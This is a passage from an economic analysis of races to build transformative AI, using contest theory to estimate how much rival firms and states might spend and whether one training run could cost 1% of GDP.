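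Without other savings, a merger of two equal rivals raises their joint profit only if there were three or fewer rivals before it. Saving a fixed cost can make a merger profitable even when there are more. If four rivals are competing and each laboratory costs $500 billion to set up, two that merge early enough to pay for only one laboratory raise their joint profit from $250 billion to $611 billion.

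Buying a stake in a rival works like a partial merger. If two firms in a raffle for a prize of 100 each owned a fifth of the other, the loser would recover part of its loss through its stake in the winner, so each would spend 18.75 instead of 25.

Rivals could also agree to spend less. If the same two firms, without the stakes, agreed to spend 10 each, each would expect a profit of 40 instead of 25. But either could then raise its spending to 21.6 and expect 46.8. If they compete again with every new model, the threat of going back to spending 25 each can deter cheating, provided that each firm values profit in the next round at least 31% as much as profit now. If one round settles everything, that threat disappears because there is no later round in which to punish cheating. An agreement may therefore be hardest to keep when rivals think transformative AI is close.

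A much stronger firm may reject a limit, just as it may reject a truce that gives both sides equal chances. In Che and Gale's auction, a firm that values the prize at 100 and faces a rival that values it at 50 would expect a profit of 50 without a limit, but only 40 if both firms could spend at most 10. If the rival valued the prize at 90, the stronger firm would accept the limit, because it would expect only 10 without one. The White House accord doesn't limit speed or spending, so it avoids this problem but does little to reduce outlays.

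### When states compete

A company can spend only what investors are willing to risk, but a state can raise money through taxes. A state may also care about denying the prize to a rival, which raises spending by widening the gap in value between winning and losing.

If the winner of a raffle between two states gains $10 trillion and the loser suffers $10 trillion in harm, each state spends $5 trillion. Their combined spending equals the winner's gain and is twice what two companies would spend competing for the same gain.

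Past technology races cost much less. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts peak annual spending at 0.4% of US GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for the Apollo programme. The same shares of today's GDP would be about $122 billion and $244 billion. The five big technology companies' forecast capex for 2026 was already about three times Apollo's peak as a share of GDP. A government could still spend more if it were afraid enough of losing, as governments do in major wars.

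The government's advantage in borrowing is smaller than it used to be. AI companies' debt in 2026 equalled 68% of the US government's new long-term borrowing, according to the JPMorgan figure in Tiarsmith (2026), *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*. A large public project funded by borrowing would compete with these companies for the same savings.

States may make more difference by easing the physical limits. Berg and Ho note that the US government can use the Defense Production Act to give a project priority for power equipment and other supplies. They estimated that a national project that spent the same share of GDP as Apollo could, by the end of 2027, train a model with about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 used. But a war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips, and developers would need time for smaller experiments before risking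 such a large run.

A government adds a rival to the race if it builds its own laboratory, but removes several if it combines the country's existing laboratories. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling American computing power would make the largest project four to five times bigger without any new chips, so a government could greatly enlarge one project without changing total spending.

### Could one training run cost 1% of GDP?

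In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy published a report on when transformative AI might become affordable. Cotra used biological comparisons, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computing it would require, and then forecast how much developers would pay for that computing. Cotra assumed that spending on computing "for a single training run" would reach at most "~1% of the GDP of the largest country", as quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

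This ceiling applies to a single run, not to a whole company or industry. Cotra thought a large project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might cost two to ten times as much as its final run. If the final run cost 1% of a year's GDP, the whole project would then cost 2% to 10%. For comparison, Cotra put the total cost of the Manhattan Project at 1.7% of a year's GDP and Apollo's four peak years at 3.6%.

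Contest theory mostly predicts total spending, but it also implies that each rival in a lottery contest between equals spends at most a quarter of the prize. With a prize of $10 trillion, five rivals would each spend $1.6 trillion. Spread over five years, that is $320 billion a year, or about 1% of US GDP. The table shows how each rival's yearly spending, as a share of US GDP, changes with the prize and the number of rivals.

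| Prize | Two rivals | Five rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| $10 trillion | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| $30 trillion | 4.7% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| $100 trillion | 15.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |

The figure in the middle of the table matches Cotra's only by coincidence, because each rival spends only part of its budget on its largest run. If that run takes between a tenth and a half of one year's budget, following Cotra's ratio, it costs $32–160 billion, or 0.1% to 0.5% of GDP. For each of five rivals to spend 1% of GDP on a single run, the prize would have to be between $20 trillion and $100 trillion.

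A run also uses up only a small part of the value of its chips, about 7% if it takes 100 days and chips lose their value over four years, as Berg and Ho assume. A run costing $320 billion would therefore need about $4.7 trillion of equipment. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would require more than 120 gigawatts, most of what JPMorgan expects the entire industry to add by 2031. Spread over a full year, the same run would need about 34 gigawatts, still far more than all of Stargate. Power and chips therefore seem likely to limit a single company's run well before it costs 1% of GDP.

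Later work mostly kept the 1% ceiling. Cotra's 2022 update lowered the chance of a billion-dollar training run by 2025 after technology shares fell, but Hadshar reports no change to the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* adopted the same 1% as an important threshold, then equal to $233 billion.

Cotra's forecast of spending growth has held up fairly well, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The large error was in expecting better algorithms to make each unit of computing about 30% more productive every year, when the actual gain was about 200%. If spending on a single training run had doubled every two years from $1 billion in 2025, it would have reached the ceiling only in the early 2040s. With efficiency improving so much faster than forecast, developers might build transformative AI before their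 spending comes close to that ceiling.

One percent of GDP looks too high as a forecast for one company's largest training run over the next few years. It has weaker support as a permanent ceiling, because spending in a raffle rises in proportion to the prize and AI could make the economy much larger. The most likely exception to the forecast is a pooled national project. If pooling made the largest run four to five times bigger, a run that would have cost 0.1% to 0.5% of GDP would cost roughly 0.4% to 2.5%.
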